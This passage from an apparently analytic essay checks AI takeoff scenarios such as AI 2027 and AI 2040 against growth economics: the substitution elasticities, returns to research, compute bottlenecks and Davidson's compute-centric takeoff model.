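Nobody has measured *σ* directly, but economists have measured how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such estimates, which gives a value of 0.3, and newer work with values from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be too high for *σ*, because they include firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines, which *σ* leaves out. This is the reason for choosing 0.3, the lowest of these values.

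Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, this share would have grown as computing got cheaper. Its decline is what an elasticity below 1 would produce.

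I find this persuasive for the computers of the last 25 years.

But those machines needed a person to direct them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a computer inverts matrices very quickly, but a human still decides which matrix to invert. An AI that also made that decision would change which tasks need people, even if *σ* did not change.

### Automation since 1950

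Jones and Tonetti use the task model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They start with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labor cannot explain. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture since 1950 and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software.

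A firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines instead of people. Productivity growth therefore equals a baseline, which includes people's own improvement at their tasks, plus capital's share of income times how much faster machines improve than people do.

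To find the gap, they need the rate at which machines have taken over tasks, which no statistical office publishes. So they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

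In private business, output per worker, adjusted for labor's changing share of income, rose 2.3 percent a year. Automation concentrated workers on fewer tasks, which at *σ* = 0.3 contributed 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, leaving a baseline of about −0.1 percent. Since productivity grew 1.2 percent and capital earned 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. This figure is a minimum, and it depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labor.

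Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. Better machines for a fixed set of tasks soon stop raising output, because the tasks people still do limit it.

The result depends heavily on the estimated automation rate. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it turns negative. Changing *σ* to 0.1 shrinks the gap much less, to 2.2 points. In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that ChatGPT's estimates were the key weak link in their results.

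Machines already do 81 percent of tasks by this count, while people still earn 58 percent of income. A scenario in which AI "automates 80 percent of tasks" could therefore describe the present or a drastic change, depending on whether its author counts all the tasks people have ever done, only the ones they do now, or the money spent on them.

### Simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. They calibrate the model to the historical record in two ways. In one, machines everywhere improve at the rate seen in private business as a whole, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, they improve at the rate seen in the computer industry, 9.5 points faster. For each case, they try three endings, in which machines eventually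 do every task, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero.

If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without this acceleration. All three long-run outcomes look the same for the next 75 years, because a task that machines will never do doesn't affect growth while people still do many others. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, but falls toward the rate at which people become more productive if some tasks stay human.

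If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones presented newer simulations in May 2026 called "Moore's Law everywhere", named after the decades-long exponential improvement of computer chips. In these simulations, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

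These runs begin in 2020. In the May version of the fast case, growth starts at 4.7 percent, more than twice the actual American rate, so the simulated economy is already years ahead of the real one. If the same process began in 2026, growth would reach 13 percent in about 2046. The fast case is best read as an estimate that weak links would delay an explosion by a few decades if machines of every kind improved like computers.

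The slow case has also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 percent in January, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May. These changes are small for a 40-year projection, but the model's projections for the more distant future are less stable. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, reports that full automation would produce infinite income in about two centuries. In the January calibration, the feedback between output and ideas was above the threshold for explosive growth, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising. In March the feedback was at 0.95 of the threshold, and growth would settle at 19 percent a year in the case where the human share shrinks forever. A modest revision of the historical data was enough to move the model below the threshold, so its projections for the year 2200 are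 not reliable.

Labor's long-run share of income is just as uncertain. Across the three endings, it falls to zero, rises to 100 percent, or stays near today's level. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models firms that automate by collecting data, points toward a falling labor share. In its model, the spread of machines to new tasks outweighs the falling cost of the tasks they already do, even when tasks are complements.

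### When machines can do every task

The argument for explosive growth begins where the weak links end. If machines can do everything people do, including build more machines, labor no longer limits output. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek review, output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is labor, and *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Labor stays roughly constant while machines multiply, so *AK* soon makes up almost all output and labor's share of income falls toward zero. If *A* is constant, the economy grows at a steady exponential rate. If better technology keeps raising *A*, growth itself accelerates.

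That steady rate equals the saving rate times *A*, minus the rate at which machines wear out. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, annual output is 40 percent of the capital stock, people invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. An economy run entirely by machines would then grow 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Full automation therefore produces explosive growth only if machines also reproduce quickly or their owners reinvest most of what they produce. If one machine can build one copy of itself a year, growth of 30 percent a year requires a saving rate of about 31 percent, and the 85 percent growth in *AI 2040* requires saving about two thirds of output.

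Natural resources could also slow growth. Trammell and Korinek add land, which is in fixed supply, and give it 5 percent of income with an elasticity of 1. Capital's share rises from 33 to 95 percent when machines replace labor. Long-run growth equals the growth of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate, so technology improving at 1.2 percent a year would support growth of 1.8 percent before full automation and 24 percent after it. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed supply of land would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect that soon, since natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

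Full automation could happen without a sudden breakthrough. As long as somebody can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. That makes rapid growth likely at some point, but it doesn't establish the date that a dated scenario needs.

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made an influential early case for explosive growth, which they defined as 30 percent a year. They considered an economy that doubles every input it can accumulate, including AI workers. If output responds with an exponent of 0.68 and the extra research adds 0.32, output exactly doubles. With any higher exponent, output more than doubles, which allows a larger increase in inputs next time, and growth accelerates. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that the 0.32 comes from past research and would probably fall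 toward zero as AI researchers multiplied. It adds that increasing returns in one industry often disappear in the economy as a whole, just as a pizzeria's gains from getting better at making pizza are eventually limited by customers wanting hamburgers.

Its further objection, that machines cannot stand in for human consumers, is weaker, because output includes investment and owners can keep buying machines for as long as the returns are good. But the objection points to a useful distinction between making machines and making what people consume. Trammell and Korinek point out that machines can multiply quickly even if only the production of machines is fully automated. If consumer services still depend on people, as in a kindergarten that insists on human teachers, consumption stays limited while the number of robots explodes. That may be a large obstacle to raising the standard of living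 200-fold.

### The dispute over weak links

Dominic Coey's reply to the weak-link view is that its model contains nothing specific to AI.

Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognized every part of it, and lists several things AI might change.

One objection is that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. They would, but companies have always had this incentive, and the historical automation rate already includes its effect. The objection succeeds only if AI makes it easier to aim research, not just more profitable.

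Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which companies could accumulate like machines and assign to tasks like people. But machines in the model can already replace people perfectly at any task they are good enough to do. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at the tasks that machines now do badly, so the suggestion is really a claim about which tasks AI will be able to do. (He also wants the model to let AI improve itself, which is a matter for theories of automated research.)

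His point about joint production is harder to answer. The model assigns each task to either people or machines, but many people now use AI to do their own tasks better. If some tasks stay human forever, output in the model eventually grows only as fast as people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year, which they chose by introspection to fit the low historical estimates. If AI made nurses and electricians 5 percent more productive every year, the model would allow growth of 5 percent a year even with these weak links. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

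The blog Bayesian Investor makes a simpler reply. The blogger, who forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, accepts the model but expects robots to match a typical worker at general labor around the end of this decade. After that, the elasticity would hardly matter, because the remaining weak links, such as energy, would no longer be human labor. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that could stay human for several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

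The two sides mostly agree about the equations. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines do everything, and the blogger's economy would grow slowly if robots stayed clumsy. They disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last essential human tasks, especially physical ones. The historical record favors a long wait. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed that they could work. But the record comes from machines that engineers had to design for one job at a time, and its data on most industries end in 2017. Progress in general-purpose robots over the next few years will be better evidence about the timing than another estimate of *σ*.

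Historical evidence gives little support to optimists who deny that *σ* is below 1 or assume that AI and labor are perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that perfect substitution requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. A scenario is easier to defend if it argues that machines will be able to do the scarce tasks than if it argues that the economy can do without those tasks.

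### Which combinations fail

The ceiling on output also gives the least automation needed for a given amount of growth. The table assumes that machine output becomes unlimited in every task machines can do, that all the workers they replace move to the remaining human tasks, and that labor starts with two thirds of income. The percentages are shares of today's wage bill, not of the number of tasks.

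| Average growth over ten years | Rise in output | *σ* = 0.1 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.6-fold | 33% | 20% | 4% | None |
| 10 percent | 2.6-fold | 56% | 42% | 24% | Under 1% |
| 30 percent | 13.8-fold | 90% | 82% | 67% | 40% |
| 70 percent | 200-fold | 99% | 97% | 91% | 73% |

The elasticities run from the lowest value that Jones and Tonetti test to the highest estimate they cite for capital and labor. At every elasticity in this range, a scenario with a decade of 30 percent growth a year fails if machines take over less than 40 percent of paid work, and one with a 200-fold rise in output fails if they take over less than 73 percent. If machines take over half of paid work, a decade of 30 percent growth fails at an elasticity of 0.5 but could pass at 0.7. Growth of 10 percent a year is hard to rule out with the theory alone, because at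 0.7 unlimited machines could deliver it with almost no further automation.

Because the assumptions are generous, failing the test is much stronger evidence against a scenario than passing is for it. A scenario that fails could still be possible if people became more productive at their remaining tasks. If their productivity doubled over the decade, the share of automation required for 30 percent growth at *σ* = 0.3 would fall from 82 to 71 percent. The test applies to growth over many years, since a single year at 30 percent would require machines to take over only 6 percent of the wage bill at that elasticity.

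Automation would also have to proceed much faster than it has in the past. To take over 82 percent of paid work in ten years, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining work each year, ten times the average US rate since 1950. The 200-fold rise would require a rate of about 36 percent, roughly 20 times the average.

*AI 2040* gives enough detail for a separate test. The share of Americans in paid work falls from 62 percent in 2027 to 8 percent in 2036–37, so about 13 percent of the original workers remain. Suppose that they do an average mix of today's work, that machines cannot do this work, and that the rest of the world follows the same pattern. Most of the people who lost their jobs have stopped working, so their labor doesn't move to the remaining tasks. Even with unlimited machines, output could then rise only 2.9-fold at *σ* = 0.3 and 12-fold at *σ* = 0.5. On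 a path where output grows 3 percent a year in 2030 and 2031 and is up 200-fold by the end of the decade, it would have to be up about 27-fold by the end of 2036, which requires a *σ* of at least 0.57.

Growth in *AI 2040* is easily consistent with its employment figure if machines could also do the jobs of most of the last 8 percent, but people prefer a human. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as work for which customers may still want a human. The growth is probably inconsistent with the figure if production still depends on most of these workers for work machines can't do.

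## Growth theory: when automated research makes progress accelerate

In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic research three times faster in January 2027 and 50 times faster by September. Replacing human researchers with AI of fixed ability would raise the pace of research only once. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement in AI has to add more research effort than the next improvement requires. Whether that happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

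### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually describe this with a semi-endogenous growth model. Call the level of technology *A* and the research input *R*. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, technology grows at the rate

*g* = *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *λ* is 1 if twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and lower if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both are 1, a field whose technology has doubled needs twice as much research to keep growing at the same rate.

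For growth to stay constant, *R*^*λ* has to rise as fast as *A*^*β*, so technology grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research input. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*, or the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Two hundred people working for a year supply as much cumulative input as 100 people working for two years.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that *A* is the efficiency of its software. Doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, which means that *r* is above 1. Each doubling of technology takes 2^(*λ*(1/*r*−1)) times as long as the one before. If *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

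| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 29 months | 12.3 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 4.6 years. Economists call this a singularity. No real technology becomes infinite, so the equations must stop applying before then.

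The threshold matters less over a few years than in the long run. Ten doublings take 4.1 years at *r* = 1.07 and 6.4 years at *r* = 0.93, although only the first case ends in a singularity. A three-year scenario can therefore have very fast progress with *r* slightly below 1 if the first doublings are fast enough.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give human population as a historical example of accelerating growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 660 years to double again, and only 40 years to complete the doubling that ended in 2000. More people had more ideas about farming, which fed still more people. Davidson et al. expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually in any such process, for instance as a technology approaches physical limits.

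### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing past growth in software efficiency by growth in research input. Epoch AI's estimates are about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. For language models, Ho and Whitfill found 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, according to a comparison in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

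These figures come from years when human researchers also had more computing power every year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start with the figure for image recognition and adjust it to a world where AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
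| Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The first adjustment doubles *r*. This factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the final estimate would be about 1.0, and with 2.5, about 1.5. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether software is above or below the threshold.

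### The size of a software-only acceleration

Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much progress AI would make before it ran out of improvements to find. They start when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labor, but the same computing power for experiments.

In Davidson and Houlden's basic model, having 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times faster speeds up progress about 15-fold, much less than 900-fold, because labor and computing have equal weight and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other. The extra researchers make progress 2.8 times faster, and the faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5. Surveys of AI researchers suggest a total speedup of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a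 range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements.

They then run a Monte Carlo simulation in which *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls to zero as software approaches its limits, which they put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the time. Since computing power stays fixed and software has supplied about half of recent progress, making three years of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress. An initial speed-up of at least sixfold would achieve this without any acceleration. The last column below gives the chance of such a speed-up, calculated from the range they chose for it.

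| Overall AI progress | Davidson and Houlden's estimate | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | About 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | About 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | About 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | About 10% | 0% |

The full-year estimates would be almost the same if progress sped up once and then stayed at that pace, though acceleration matters more for the shorter period. With the median values, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, because duplicated work and fixed computing power weaken the feedback. The 60 percent therefore depends more on the initial speed-up, which comes mainly from surveys and judgment, than on *r*.

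Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. It leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress, and pauses for safety checks, which would slow it. The limits of software are especially uncertain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on very dramatic explosions.

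The model also offers a rough test of *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden calculate that the scenario's supporting forecast fits about ten years of AI progress into 13 months. Their model gives about a 20 percent chance of faster progress than that, so the scenario is fast but within the model's range. The comparison depends on a guess about how much computing it would take to turn an average researcher into a superhuman one.

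### Feedback between technologies

AI can also help design chips, and robots can help make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that *r* is around 1 for software and about 4 for chip technology. They put the chance that feedback alone would sustain acceleration at 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. With all three, the chance rises to 90 percent. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

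Acceleration is more likely when several technologies improve together, because progress in one helps research in the others. Better software and better chips each let a company run more AI researchers, who can then work on both. In a simple model, the values of *r* add up, and progress accelerates if their sum is above 1. If software and chips each had *r* = 0.6, progress in either one alone would slow down, but progress in the two together would accelerate.

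*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. In the technological feedback loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

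*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for growth to accelerate. The modeler lists everything that can accumulate, such as algorithms, data and chips. For each pair, she estimates how many percent faster one item accumulates when there is 1 percent more of the other. These numbers form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue is above 1. Roughly, this means that when the items increase together in suitable proportions, the rate at which each accumulates rises by a larger percentage than the item itself.

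Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The six years start once this automation is in place, so the result doesn't give a calendar date.

A small amount of automation in other sectors can matter if software is already near the threshold. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between people and AI in research is 1. A sector where AI does 5 percent of the research then adds 5 percent of its *r* to the total. If software has an *r* of 0.9 and chip technology has an *r* of 4, the total is 0.9 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.1, which is enough for acceleration.

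With a lower elasticity, the tasks that people still do would eventually limit research, just as weak links limit output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

### Research tasks that stay human

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research to work out the speed needed for a software-only explosion. The basic semi-endogenous model treats research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the most gifted scientist. In Tadepalli's model, no number of AI copies can do a task beyond their ability.

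AI can then improve in two ways. It can become more efficient, doing more research per unit of computing on tasks it already does, or more capable, doing tasks that only people could do before. With greater efficiency alone, the tasks left to people would hold up research, while greater capability alone would spread the same AI labor over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures. The return for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the return for capability is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles.

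Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research growth of 0.86 a year, both as continuous rates, and gets efficiency returns of 1.07. For capability he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of that growth to better software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

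Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations is better supported. So for a fast-takeoff scenario, how quickly AI gets cheaper at a given research task probably matters more than how soon it can do every task.

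The figure for capability may be too high. It assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as the 96 tasks in METR's test, but evaluators can rarely time people on projects that last months. If long projects make up a larger share of real research than of the test, each doubling of the time horizon automates less research. With this input at the low end of Tadepalli's range and the others unchanged, capability returns would be about 1.4, which is still enough for progress to accelerate.

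### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli counts the computing needed to run AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. If a company with a fixed stock of chips has a million times as many researchers, each gets a millionth as much computing for experiments. The effect on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing.

The limits on gains from free tasks also apply to research. If researchers account for half of research spending and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited free AI researchers would only double the speed of research. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives a maximum speed-up of about 30-fold for an elasticity equivalent to 0.83. The 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* would require an elasticity of at least 0.85, or computing to make up a smaller share of spending.

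A reader of Davidson's note objected that these ceilings wrongly treat today's mix of labor and computing as the natural starting point. Davidson agreed that the ratio between the two has varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit, which is evidence against a low elasticity. But he found the objection weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, rather than computing in general, because those experiments require more computing as the models grow.

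*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity both ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It estimated how much more computing per employee the companies used when computing became cheaper relative to wages.

| Research input other than labor | Estimated elasticity | Condition for a software-only explosion |
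|---|---|---|
| Computing in general | 2.58 | *λ* above *β*, so *r* above 1 |
| Experiments near the size of leading models | −0.10, or effectively zero | *β* below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the second condition fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, at which limited computing slows research but doesn't cap it. In that case, if computing has half the weight, *λ* must be more than twice *β* for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's *r* already includes this correction.

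The two estimates disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more computing per employee, which suggests that they could easily substitute computing for employees. But leading models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so an experiment as large as a leading model became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which is consistent with researchers needing large experiments.

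The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the second estimate actually measures how staff numbers varied with prices and model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate from Epoch AI that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

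Better algorithms might relieve the bottleneck by reducing the computing each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson make this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), noting that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms don't relieve the bottleneck. They make computing more efficient by the same factor for experiments and for training, so if the company uses them to train a stronger leading model, it can run no more experiments at the new model's size than it could previously run at the old model's size.

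Cunningham and colleagues add another way computing could limit progress. Past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find algorithms they couldn't fully use. But companies may have looked for such algorithms only because their computing was growing, in which case they would look for different ones if that growth stopped.

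An experiment could settle more of this than another analysis of old company accounts. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue for running them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

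### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or computing. They multiply the returns to research, the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. Progress in capability accelerates if the product is above 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They use a value of 1 for the returns to research because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, so for progress to accelerate, each additional point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

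The actual gain has probably been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points on the index, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

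The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. One of the estimates they list is tenfold a year for the whole of AI development, which would more than double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the reported gain. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, below even this lower threshold. Faster growth in research input would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

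Even if the product exceeds 1, acceleration could be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's resource use to zero would double overall efficiency, and further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is better at some parts of research than others, especially those where it can easily check results.

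They also think progress in algorithms and mathematics is more likely to accelerate in the near term than progress in the broad abilities that raise economic output. Those abilities may need data that faster algorithmic research doesn't supply. A scenario that goes from faster AI research to explosive economic growth therefore needs separate evidence that AI will become good at work outside the laboratory.

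## Compute-based models of takeoff

Returns to research show whether AI progress can speed up, but testing a scenario's dates also requires estimating how much more capable AI must become to reach each milestone and how fast it is improving. Compute-based models measure both in effective compute. They assign each milestone an amount of effective compute and project its growth, which the models assume will speed up as AI takes over more research. They can also estimate the length of takeoff, the period between AI that automates part of AI research and AI far beyond human ability.

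### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Takeoff in this sense ends when AI matches human professionals, and Davidson expected superintelligence to follow within a year.

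He treated takeoff as a distance that AI crosses at some speed. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that 10^32 would be enough for 20 percent of tasks. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24. The gap between his two milestones is four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. One of his arguments was that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Another argument, based on how intelligence varies with brain size, suggested only about two.

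The speed of takeoff depends on effective compute, which is the product of software efficiency, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the money companies spend on the largest training run. Davidson roughly estimated that without any help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last eight years. A more careful version that included further bottlenecks gave 12 years.

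AI shortens this by doing research. Davidson uses the task model from growth theory with an elasticity of two thirds. Automating half of research tasks then raises research output at least twofold, and up to eightfold with unlimited AI labor.

Investment adds a second feedback loop. Davidson assumes the world will "wake up" to AI's value once it can automate about 6 percent of tasks. Companies then raise research spending faster and give the largest training run a growing share of the world's chips. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents ordinary goods, hardware research and software research with the same kind of production function. Their output in one period determines how much capital, computing and automation the economy has in the next.

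With Davidson's best-guess inputs, automation cuts takeoff from 12 years to five. In a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs, the median was about three years, and 80 percent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He then adjusted for things he had not modeled, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. The median stayed at three years, but that 80 percent range widened to between 0.3 and 20 years.

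In the model, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation earlier for a given final requirement, because AI that can do 20 percent of tasks arrives sooner and starts helping with research. Scenario writers who assume AI is barely useful until just before it becomes superhuman therefore have to explain how people got that far so quickly on their own.

### Dates from Davidson's model

In Davidson's original simulation, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. When he lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the median date moved to late 2033. *AI 2027* requires such AI by December 2027, when its superintelligence arrives. The probability of this was between 1 and 10 percent in the original simulation and between 10 and 20 percent with the lower requirement.

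A simpler calculation shows why the requirement matters so much. *AI 2027* mentions a training run of 10^28 operations. The table gives the year when software would be efficient enough for a run of that size to produce an AI that can automate all cognitive tasks, for different rates of software progress since the start of 2020.

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Software gain needed | Efficiency doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles every year | Triples every year |
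|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 operations | 1,000-fold | 2045 | 2030 | 2026 |
| 10^36 operations | 100 million-fold | 2086 | 2047 | 2037 |

Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which he called conservative because most measurements in specific fields gave doubling times of one or two years. Cunningham and colleagues' more recent figure is a tripling every year. At that rate, *AI 2027* meets the lower requirement even if AI never speeds up research. Under the higher requirement, software would still be about 15,000 times too inefficient at the end of 2027, unless AI had sped up research enormously or the company had trained on far more chips.

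Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data. So most of the difference between his original forecast and *AI 2027* came from inputs that have since been revised based on new measurements, although the training requirement is still a guess.

The model can also test growth in *AI 2040*. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years when full automation of cognitive tasks is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. The scenario's economy grows 85 percent a year, doubling every 1.1 years. This is slower than the simulated growth one year before full automation, even though it comes after AI has reached the level of top experts. But Davidson thought his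 growth rates were too high, because the model assumes that AI is put to work on a task as soon as it can do it. Moll and Imas expect slow growth largely because they doubt that AI will be adopted this quickly, so their objection still stands even if the scenario's growth is plausible under Davidson's model.

### The takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*

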